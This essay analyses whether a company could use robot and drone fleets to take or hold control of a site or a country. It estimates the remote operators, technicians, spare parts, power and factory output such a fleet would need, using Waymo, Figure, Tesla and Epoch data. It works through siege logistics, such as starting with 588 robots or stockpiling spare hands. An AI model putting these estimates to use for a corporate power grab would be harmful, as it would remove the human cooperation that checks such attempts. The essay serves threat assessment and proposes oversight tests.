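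In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured the soldiers there using only aerial drones and ground robots. It said one robot exploded at the soldiers' dugout, and they surrendered as a second approached. By early 2026, a Ukrainian robot unit had also reported that one robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for about six weeks, with regular servicing. Both accounts come from the units themselves, which have an interest in advertising their successes.

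People controlled the robots remotely in both operations. Some newer models can follow a route by themselves, but a person typically drives and decides when to fire. A drone pilot often watches the road ahead for the driver, so one ground robot can occupy two or more people. These robots keep soldiers out of danger, but they barely reduce the number of people who have to cooperate.

For a company trying to control a country, relying on remote operators would defeat much of the purpose of using robots. By the formula above, it would need 125,000 operators on shift to run 100,000 robots, more people than the soldiers and police the robots were supposed to replace. Holding a single site with 300 robots would take only about 375 operators on shift, or 1,500 on the payroll, and a large company could hire that many. They might also be easier to recruit than mercenaries because they would not be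 risking their lives. A company could therefore attempt the smallest kind of rivalry without crossing this threshold, provided its operators stayed loyal and its radio links survived.

### Humanoids in homes, factories and shops

Humanoid makers have often shown robots doing things that the software could not yet do alone. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to Understanding AI, it is "pretty clear" that people were controlling them remotely, which suggests that the hardware was good enough to tend a bar before the software was.

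More than a year later, Optimus was doing little productive work. On a January 2026 earnings call, Musk said that the robots were "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and were mainly there to learn, according to *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026), the trade website Humanoid Guide's summary of another outlet's review. This admission is more informative than a staged demonstration because Musk had an incentive to claim more.

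The startup 1X has been open about using people to control NEO, its humanoid for homes. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it said an employee could take over the robot, with the owner's permission, for chores NEO had not yet learned. A person teleoperated NEO throughout a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal that month. In 2026, 1X still aimed to put the robots in homes by the end of the year, though its testing programme would exclude families with young children. Understanding AI expects the first home robots from any company to be few, and some to rely heavily on teleoperation.

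This can be a reasonable way to start a business. The operator finishes the customer's chore, and the company gets another demonstration for training. But sales figures could then be very misleading about a fleet's independence. If a company sold 10,000 home robots that needed an operator for half their working time, it would need 6,250 people on shift to run them all at once. A fleet of 100,000 robots that needed an operator for 5 per cent of their working time would require the same number of people.

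XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, says its humanoid robot IRON runs its AI model on the robot, with no remote operator (Holden, 2026, *XPENG IRON Humanoid Robot Heads to Mass Production in January*). The company presented the finished version in Guangzhou on 25 November 2026. It plans to begin mass production in January 2027 and to use the first robots in its own stores.

Running the model on board lets XPENG's robot move without a connection to a data centre, which would be valuable if an opponent cut its communications. But it does not show that the robot can cope alone with whatever happens. A robot in a shop may need no remote help only because nearby employees can pick up what it drops or restart it when it freezes. XPENG could support its claim by publishing how often shop staff have to step in. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the claim.

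### Driverless cars

Robotaxis provide much better evidence, because thousands of them operate among the public every day. On 17 February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), took 70 to be the total number of agents Waymo employs. If Waymo needs four agents for each one on duty, as Aurora's rota implies, the total is about 280.

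The figures work out to 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any given time. Waymo's fleet drove just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If moving cars averaged 15 to 20 miles per hour, a guess for city traffic with stops, about 1,200 to 1,600 were moving at once, or 17 to 23 per agent. At the same ratio, 100,000 working robots would need roughly 4,400 to 5,900 agents on shift, close to the 5 per cent row of the table.

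The cars probably need help for much less than 5 per cent of their driving time, because agents must have some idle time and part of their work, such as checking whether a car is clean, has nothing to do with driving. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. But all seven companies that Markey questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so nobody outside them can fill in the most important term in the formula. Markey's office has announced plans for a bill that would require companies to report on remote assistance.

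Waymo has kept growing since then. It had more than 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, and they were driving about six million miles a week by late November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). Waymo does not appear to have updated its figure of about 70 agents on duty. If it still had that many, each would be covering about 50% more miles than in February.

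Tesla has disclosed less, and did not say how many remote operators it has. In its letter, Tesla describes its Austin robotaxi service as fully autonomous since June 2025, although the service began with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Its remote operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's agents have a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training.

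On this evidence, robotaxis are firmly at the level of remote assistance. They are well ahead of humanoids, but their task is narrower. A taxi follows mapped streets and traffic rules, and it can usually stop when its software can't handle a situation. A general-purpose robot in an unfamiliar building has no such rules to follow, and in a conflict it can't stop and wait.

### When every robot needs help at once

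The staffing formula uses an average, so it works only if robots run into trouble at different times. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars ran into the same trouble at once when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (2026), the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m.

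Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, though news reports and a city agency reported the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

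Even temporary stops can cause considerable disruption. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

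Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is fair, since the cars could handle dark signals and mostly did. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and kept them as it grew. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may not be able to free them, because the cars have to move in the right order.

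Waymo has since made it less likely that another power cut will cause the same jam. It can now tell cars that their region has lost power, so they ask for fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in these requests triggers an internal alert. The company says it has also improved its emergency staffing, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many people it had added. The county's transport planning agency noted that they also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic (SFCTA, 2026).

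Waymo made the repair by giving its cars more context and letting them proceed more often without asking, rather than by inventing a new way to cross a junction. The need for human help is therefore partly a choice. A company that cared less about accidents could go much further and tell its robots to act on their best guess. Records from cautious civilian services may thus overstate how much help a fleet would need if its owner were prepared to hurt people.

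A company that uses greater autonomy to dismiss most of its operators also loses the reserve staff it would need when many robots require help at once. Suppose a tenth of 100,000 robots get confused at the same time, and each needs one minute of an operator's attention. A staff of 6,250 could handle the 10,000 requests in about two minutes. A staff of 63 would need more than two and a half hours, even if it did nothing else.

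An opponent could cause such a day on purpose, without touching the radio link. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Police who wanted to stop a corporate fleet could switch off the street lighting, fill a road with smoke or put up barriers unlike any in the robots' training, and do it in many places at once. The company could tell its robots to carry on regardless, but then a mistake in their shared software could make thousands of them err in the same way, with too few people watching to correct it.

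## Charging, maintenance and self-repair

A fleet that works without remote operators still needs people to look after its robots. Batteries run flat within hours, gears wear down and cables snap. If the technicians walked out, the number of working robots would fall gradually. Technicians have to be near the robots, so they cannot do the job from abroad, and the police can stop them at the gate.

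Robots would need four abilities to operate without technicians: recharging or swapping a battery unaided, diagnosing a fault, replacing a broken module such as a hand, and making the spare part. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTECH advertises "24/7 Continuous Operation" for a robot that can change its own battery, but that is only one of the four abilities, and the robot would still stop at its first serious breakdown.

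| Ability | In regular use | In laboratories and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Recharging or swapping a battery | Many robots dock and charge themselves | Humanoids have swapped their own batteries |
| Diagnosing a fault | Software warns of wear in factory machines, and people do the repair | Humanoid makers claim some self-diagnosis |
| Replacing a module | Factory arms exchange tools that have a quick coupling | Simple modular robots have replaced parts of themselves |
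| Making the spare part | No known case without people | No known case without people |

### How charging and breakdowns shrink a fleet

Charging takes a fixed share of a robot's time:

time available after charging = running time ÷ (running time + charging time)

As an illustration, a robot that runs for 4 hours and then charges for 1 hour is available 80 per cent of the time. Breakdowns reduce this further. They depend on the mean time between failures, which is the average number of operating hours before a robot breaks down and needs repair:

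availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + repair time)

If the robot in the example runs for 500 hours between failures and each repair takes 24 hours, including any wait for a part, it is in working order for 500 ÷ 524, or about 95 per cent, of the time. Multiplying the two shares gives 76 per cent. The true figure is slightly higher because a robot doesn't use up operating hours while it charges. A company that needed 100,000 of these robots on duty would have to own about 131,000.

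The availability formula assumes that somebody repairs the robots. If nobody does, and a breakdown is equally likely in every hour of use, the share of robots still working after *t* operating hours is *e* raised to the power of −*t* ÷ mean time between failures. A robot used 16 hours a day runs for 480 hours in 30 days. With a mean of 500 hours between failures, about 38 per cent of the fleet would still work after 30 days, and half would have failed by day 22.

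| Mean time between failures | Still working after 3 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 62% | 1% | 0% |
| 500 hours | 91% | 38% | 6% |
| 2,000 hours | 98% | 79% | 49% |
| 5,000 hours | 99% | 91% | 75% |

These figures leave out damage by an opponent. They also assume that robots fail at random, whereas parts that wear out tend to fail at about the same age. A fleet from a single production run might work well for several weeks and then mostly break down within days.

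Repair would hardly matter in a coup that lasted three days. In a longer siege of one site, the company could bring robots out of storage as others broke down. To keep 300 working for a month, it would need to replace about 300 × 480 ÷ 500 = 288, so it could start with 588 robots and no technicians. It could also keep a few technicians inside. The 300 robots would have about ten breakdowns a day in total, and five people could keep up if each repair took four hours of work.

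Controlling a country is much more demanding. A working fleet of 100,000 robots would suffer 3,200 breakdowns a day and need about 1,600 technicians at work every day. If the company replaced broken robots instead of repairing them, it would need 96,000 new ones a month. A strike by technicians would take weeks to stop the fleet, whereas a walkout by remote operators could stop it within minutes. The delay would give the company time to recruit other technicians or force the strikers back to work.

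An inspector could test for this threshold by keeping technicians and deliveries away from a fleet for 30 days while it worked 16 hours a day. A reasonable standard would be that 90 per cent of the initially working robots still work at the end. Robots that couldn't make repairs would need to average about 4,600 hours between failures to pass, but less durable robots could pass if they repaired one another.

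### Charging without people

For years, robot vacuum cleaners and four-legged inspection robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot have returned to their docks to recharge. Among humanoids, Agility's Digit can dock by itself, and Figure 03, from the American startup Figure, charges wirelessly through its feet when it steps onto a stand. According to Figure, the battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, lasts about five hours and charges at 2 kilowatts. This implies availability of a little over 80 per cent, close to the example above.

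UBTECH's Walker S2 can avoid most of the wait for charging by swapping its own batteries. *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a company video in which the robot walks to a charging station, takes a flat battery out of its body, puts it in a dock and inserts a fresh one. The robot has two batteries, so it can run on one while it replaces the other. UBTECH says the swap takes less than three minutes and that the robot decides whether to swap or charge based on how urgent its tasks are. If a battery lasted four hours and took an hour to charge, a three-minute swap would raise availability from 80 to nearly 99 per cent. The batteries would still need charging, so 100 working robots would keep about 25 extra batteries in the docks.

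UBTECH had built about 1,000 of these robots by the end of 2025, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, says the company's partnerships with big technology firms have so far been pilots and concept tests. There seem to be no public figures on how often the swap fails in customers' factories. Even if only one swap in 100 failed, a robot with four-hour batteries would get stuck on average every 400 operating hours, more often than it breaks down in the example.

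Driverless taxis drive themselves through traffic to a depot, but workers there typically plug them in and clean them.

Self-charging is also useless without electricity, which a government can cut off. Judging by Figure 03's battery, a humanoid uses about half a kilowatt on average. At that rate, 300 robots need 150 kilowatts, which one diesel generator could supply with about 1,000 litres of fuel a day. A company could store a month's fuel in a large tank. A fleet of 100,000 would need about 50 megawatts. It could spread this demand over many sites, but it would have to defend power stations or many solar panels.

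### How often robots break down

Figure has published more about one factory trial than most of its rivals have about any of theirs. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, the company's previous model, picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. The trial used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time.

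Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and identifies the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm must fit three directions of movement into a small space that heats up easily. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed this board and the moving cables from its next model, so each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer.

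But Figure doesn't state how many failures there were. Over 1,250 hours, five failures would mean an average of 250 hours between failures, and 50 would mean 25. Even a perfect record would have proved little, because robots that averaged only 420 hours between failures would get through a trial of that length without a breakdown about one time in 20.

Figure also set targets without publishing the results. It wanted no one to have to pause or reset the robot during a shift, and all three parts to be placed correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles. A 10-hour shift has about 430 cycles at the required 84 seconds each, so a robot that only just met the accuracy target could still misplace parts in four cycles per shift. The robots also loaded fewer parts than their running time would suggest. At the required pace, they could have loaded 90,000 parts in 700 hours. They may have been slow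 or spent much of the time waiting for the line.

A BMW manager confirmed in *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* (Automotive Manufacturing Solutions) that the plant had successfully completed the pilot and planned to use Figure 03 to sort parts. This is good evidence that BMW found the trial worthwhile, but no independent party appears to have checked the reliability claims.

Agility's Digit has far more operating time. Interesting Engineering reports over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites and estimates that about 75 robots are in service, with a possible range of 40 to 150. With 75 robots, the average is under 900 hours each, or less than two months at 16 hours a day. A count of failures over 65,000 hours would give a good estimate of the mean time between failures. Agility probably has that count but does not seem to have published it. Interesting Engineering advises customers to ask for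 the average hours between unplanned interventions, which it lists among the figures that no company likes to volunteer.

On an earnings call in October 2026, Musk said Tesla still had to solve problems with Optimus's AI, mechanical design and reliability before it could deliver any of the robots to outside customers, which he expected around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one aim is for a robot not to wear out after a month of use. This is Lambert's paraphrase, and it doesn't show that today's robots last a month. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) also reports that Musk admitted the design must improve before Optimus can work for long periods without frequent repairs.

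The hands are the worst problem. Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal like human skin. A Tesla engineer on the call also mentioned doubts about the reliability of the robot's custom gears. A month earlier, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the hands were fragile. The version Tesla was building then still wasn't the one it planned to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

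Humanoid robots are hard to make reliable because they have so many parts. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Optimus has about 10,000. Failure rates add up, so if all parts were equally likely to fail and any failure stopped the robot, each part would have to last five million hours on average for the robot to average 500 hours before breaking down. In practice, most parts, such as screws and brackets, hardly ever fail, and a few moving parts cause most failures. Improving those few could make the robot much more reliable.

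Factories may reject robots that would be reliable enough for a fleet meant to hold ground. *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, from the Argentine newspaper La Opinión, points out that a robot that works 95 per cent of the time may be useless on a production line, where one stoppage halts everything. A company guarding a fence could post a few extra robots to cover for any that fail.

### Diagnosing faults

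Robots usually show signs of trouble before they fail. A joint with worn gears, for example, may draw more current or run hotter than usual for the same movement. BMW Group's *predictive maintenance* describes software that looks for such anomalies in the machines that build engines and motor casings. The software uses simple statistics for most machines and AI for the more complex cases. When maintenance is due, it alerts employees, who still do the work themselves.

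UBTECH claims more for the Walker S2, describing it as capable of "autonomous anomaly detection and handling" in a press release carried by AAP as *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. An anomaly could be anything from a dropped box to a failing motor, so the phrase doesn't show that the robot can detect its own mechanical faults.

Finding the cause of a fault is often harder than noticing the fault. A robot that keeps dropping things may have a worn finger, a loose cable, a dirty camera or a software error. If the fleet replaces the wrong part, it wastes a good one and the robot still doesn't work.

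### Robots that replace their own parts

In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published experiments on "robot metabolism", in which a machine grows or repairs itself with parts from its surroundings or from other robots. Their robots are made of identical bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at both ends. The bars crawl towards one another, join into flat shapes and fold themselves into a tetrahedron. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Robots could also drop a dead bar and take on a fresh one.

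The experiments show that a machine can replace part of itself if its designers make every part interchangeable, but they are far from showing that a humanoid could replace a forearm. The magnets snap together at many angles, whereas a forearm has bolts, wires and sensors that must line up exactly. Even in the lab, robots struggle to connect cables inside a computer. The repaired robot might also need recalibration. At BMW, Figure had to build special tools to make robots of the same model perform consistently.

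Better design could make repair much easier. Factory arms have swapped grippers and welding tools at a rack for decades, using couplings that lock each tool in place and connect its power and data. A battery swap works on the same principle. A company could build such couplings into its humanoids' wrists, so that a robot could replace its own worn hand at a rack. This would take far less dexterity than repairing the hand, which is the part Tesla finds hardest to make durable.

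Module replacement would be valuable even without new parts, because the robots could take working modules from broken robots. Suppose each robot in the example consists of ten modules that are equally likely to fail. A robot fails every 500 hours on average, but each module fails only every 5,000 hours. After 30 days without technicians, 91 per cent of each kind of module would still work. If the robots could find the faults and recombine the good modules perfectly, they could keep about 91 per cent of the fleet going, compared with 38 per cent without swapping modules. After 90 days, the figures would be 75 per cent and 6 per cent.

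The module that fails most often limits this strategy. If hands caused half of all failures, the fleet would run short of hands while it still had plenty of good legs, and only about 62 per cent of the robots could work after 30 days. A company preparing for a siege would therefore benefit from stockpiling spare hands.

As of late 2026, no company appears to have publicly shown one humanoid diagnosing and repairing another in regular service. BMW's next humanoids will sort parts, while people do the maintenance. In Ukraine, a robot that reportedly held a frontline position for about six weeks needed regular servicing. A company may have demonstrated robot-to-robot repair privately, but if it could cut its maintenance costs this way, it would have good reason to advertise it.

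Stripping broken robots for parts only delays the shortage. In the example with ten equal modules, the fleet would be down to about 31 per cent after a year, even with perfect repairs. To last longer, it would need new motors, gears, batteries and chips, and so a factory to make them.

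## Manufacturing robots by the million

A company that wanted to control a country would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of robots, and would have to replace the ones it lost. Factories already make drones and robot vacuum cleaners by the million. They make far fewer humanoids, and research firms disagree about how many there are.

### How many humanoids companies make

Companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, puts production that year at about 16,000. Shipments include only robots sent to customers, while production also includes those that stay in the maker's own buildings. The robots that stay matter most for a corporate fleet,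 because the company can use them without a buyer's cooperation.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of almost two.

| Research firm | Humanoids worldwide, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | about 22,000 shipped |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 shipped |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 sold |

The lowest figure comes from the technology news site TechNode, and the two highest come from *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives more than 38,000 shipments for the first nine months and more than 16,000 for the third quarter, and Counterpoint's figure is the difference between the two.

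The firms probably disagree partly because they count different robots as humanoids. Frost & Sullivan's total implies average revenue of $15,000 per robot, on revenue of $540 million, whereas Morgan Stanley put the average price in 2025 at $46,000. This suggests that Frost & Sullivan counted many small, cheap models. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, and its founder says the company has made 10,000 to 20,000 of them since May 2024. The MATRIX-3, from the Shanghai startup Matrix Robotics, is 1.7 metres tall and costs about $99,000. Each counts as one humanoid, but a G1 can carry only a few kilograms, so the number of humanoids is a poor guide to how many could defend a gate.

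Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. Smart Analytics Global put their share at more than 97 per cent, with AgiBot shipping 8,400 robots and Unitree 5,900. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) both use IDC's data but give very different shares. The lower figure may be the share of robots sold to buyers in China, and the higher one the share made by Chinese companies.

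China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. To reach that total by Counterpoint's count of shipments, makers would have to ship about 62,000 in the last quarter, almost four times as many as in the third. The official figure is more plausible if it includes unsold robots and small home models. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company whose home robots cost about $3,000 each, announced its 5,000th on 25 October and its 10,000th two weeks later, a pace of about 130,000 a year.

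Most of the growth comes from robots that greet and guide people in theme parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint considers manufacturing and warehouse work still at the proof-of-concept stage. Chan quotes an investor who doubts that companies can start mass production until there is more demand, and in 2025 the Chinese government warned of a bubble.

In the United States, Tesla is trying to build humanoid robots in the same volumes as cars. In its third-quarter report of October 2026, the company announced that it had started production on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, and called the output "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla said the line was in its "initial ramp" and did not say how many robots it had made, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició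 la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

The line is designed to make a million robots a year but could take a long time to reach that rate. Musk had predicted 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025, according to the electric-vehicle site Electrek, but Omdia puts the actual number at a few hundred at most. Electrek also notes that Tesla's Cybertruck took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla already knew how to make cars. Musk expects output to grow slowly for a long time at first because so many of the robot's parts are new.

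### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type companies made in 2025, and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

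If this trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. It did continue into 2026, though. Smart Analytics Global's count rose from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, which implies a doubling about every six months. IDC's growth rate of 432 per cent implies a doubling about every five months.

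They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable. Companies buy these robots for inspection, security and surveillance, tasks that would also make up much of a fleet's work at a defended site. The cheapest now cost about $1,600, because Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent.

Robot production could speed up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and everyone wanted them. To estimate by how much, Denain and Rivière looked at how wars had changed the growth of other industries. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means that output doubles each year, and the last column is the later factor divided by the earlier one.

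| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

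They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases. Four-legged robots double every 10 months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every seven months, and by 2.2 gives about 5, or a doubling every five months.

In the study's scenario for humanoids, demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

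Civilian demand for robot workers could be much larger than demand in any of these wars, so production might grow faster. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. A company secretly planning to defy its government might get the same help while the government saw it as a national champion, but it would lose that help once its intentions became known.

### Factories and gears

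New robots also need new factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China if cost is not a constraint. Elsewhere, a new plant typically takes two years or more. Converting a car factory is faster. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla's last cars left the old Fremont line in early May 2026, and Optimus production began there less than six months later.

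The study estimates the space and staff required from Agility's RoboFab, a US plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year but has a target of 10,000. It assumes that such a plant could make about 60 per cent of the target, or 0.09 robots per square foot each year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant, roughly 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

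A fleet large enough for a small country would need far less space and staff. By the same ratios, a company could assemble 100,000 robots a year in a fifth of the Texas plant with 400 to 1,200 people. At RoboFab's planned ratio of 500 people for 10,000 robots, the same output would take about 5,000 people. A large company could easily hire either number, but these figures leave out everyone who makes the parts.

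The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades the speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The relatively simple model that Denain and Rivière used needs six planetary reducers, for joints that bear heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

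3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

Existing factories could therefore make enough of these gears for at most half a million humanoids a year, about 30 times the number produced in 2025, and only if nobody else bought any. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this ceiling around the end of 2027. The next limits would be torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint angles, at 1.25 million humanoids a year with current output, and then servo motors, at about 4.5 million. The world makes far more cameras and batteries than robots could use.

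If Optimus had the same joints as Epoch's model, building a million robots a year on the Fremont line would take 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world makes. The shortage could be worse, because Tesla's current hands have about 50 actuators each. Denain and Rivière estimate that if much of the industry adopted such hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them. A company might therefore have to choose between building more robots and giving them better hands.

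Makers can expand the supply of reducers because they are much easier to make than computer chips and do not require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and that a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. They estimate the annual production rates the world could reach by the end of 2030 if the surge came at the end of 2027, also allowing for the time needed to build factories.

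| Type | Achievable | More ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The figures for humanoids are lower than the wartime comparison suggested, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. The figures also depend on the surge happening, which would require robots that can do most manual work. Evidence from homes and simulators suggests that robots in late 2026 were still far from being able to do this.

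Drones are already useful, and small workshops can make them in huge numbers. In wartime Ukraine, production of small piloted attack drones rose to over 2 million a year, at first without traditional factories. A company that needed only drones would face no serious manufacturing barrier. The bottleneck is making humanoids, which are needed for tasks that drones can't do, such as searching homes and guarding prisoners.

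### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher number. He starts from the total weight of the cars made each year, which is about 90 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories were half as efficient at making robots, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years once robots can replace people in many physical jobs.

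Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to build. Much of a car is body panels and frame, while a humanoid packs dozens of motors and gearboxes into a twentieth of the weight. Floor space gives a very different answer. Denain and Rivière found that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, against 0.09 humanoids, so converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. That is 160 times as many as current reducer output could support. One reader of Todd's article objected that the real difficulty is moving materials through several layers of suppliers, and that robots resemble surgical machines more than cars, and he expected the scale-up to take 20 years.

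Todd calls his figures order-of-magnitude estimates and accepts that the process could take much longer. He calculates that without car factories, increasing production from 10,000 to a billion robots a year would take 17 years, even if output doubled every year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a billion robots a year within five years seemed about right if the world mobilised as it did in the Second World War. He recalled that output of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. But going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. Two years of tenfold growth followed by three of doubling, which is closer to the history he described, would give only 8 million, within Epoch's range of 5 to 10 million. Todd doubted that wartime industry had ever kept up tenfold growth for so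 long. Reaching a billion would take nearly eight years at the growth rate of American tank production, the fastest among the wartime vehicles Epoch compared.

Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI could get robot production into the millions in about a year if it directed the whole process and governments removed the red tape. He called his estimates wild guesses. Epoch's study deliberately excludes this scenario and assumes that ordinary people run the factories.

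Todd's argument about cost is stronger. Many products become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time output doubles, and he takes 20 per cent as a middle value. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in output, would cut the price to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its starting level. A robot that costs $100,000 would then cost about $10,700.

A large company could therefore probably afford a large robot fleet. At the availability calculated for the example robot in the last section, it would need to own about 131,000 robots to keep 100,000 on duty. At $100,000 each, they would cost $13 billion, about half of the more than $25 billion that Tesla planned to invest in 2026. At $10,700 each, they would cost $1.4 billion.

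### Robots that build robots

Factories need workers and suppliers, who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers what would happen if robots did all their work.

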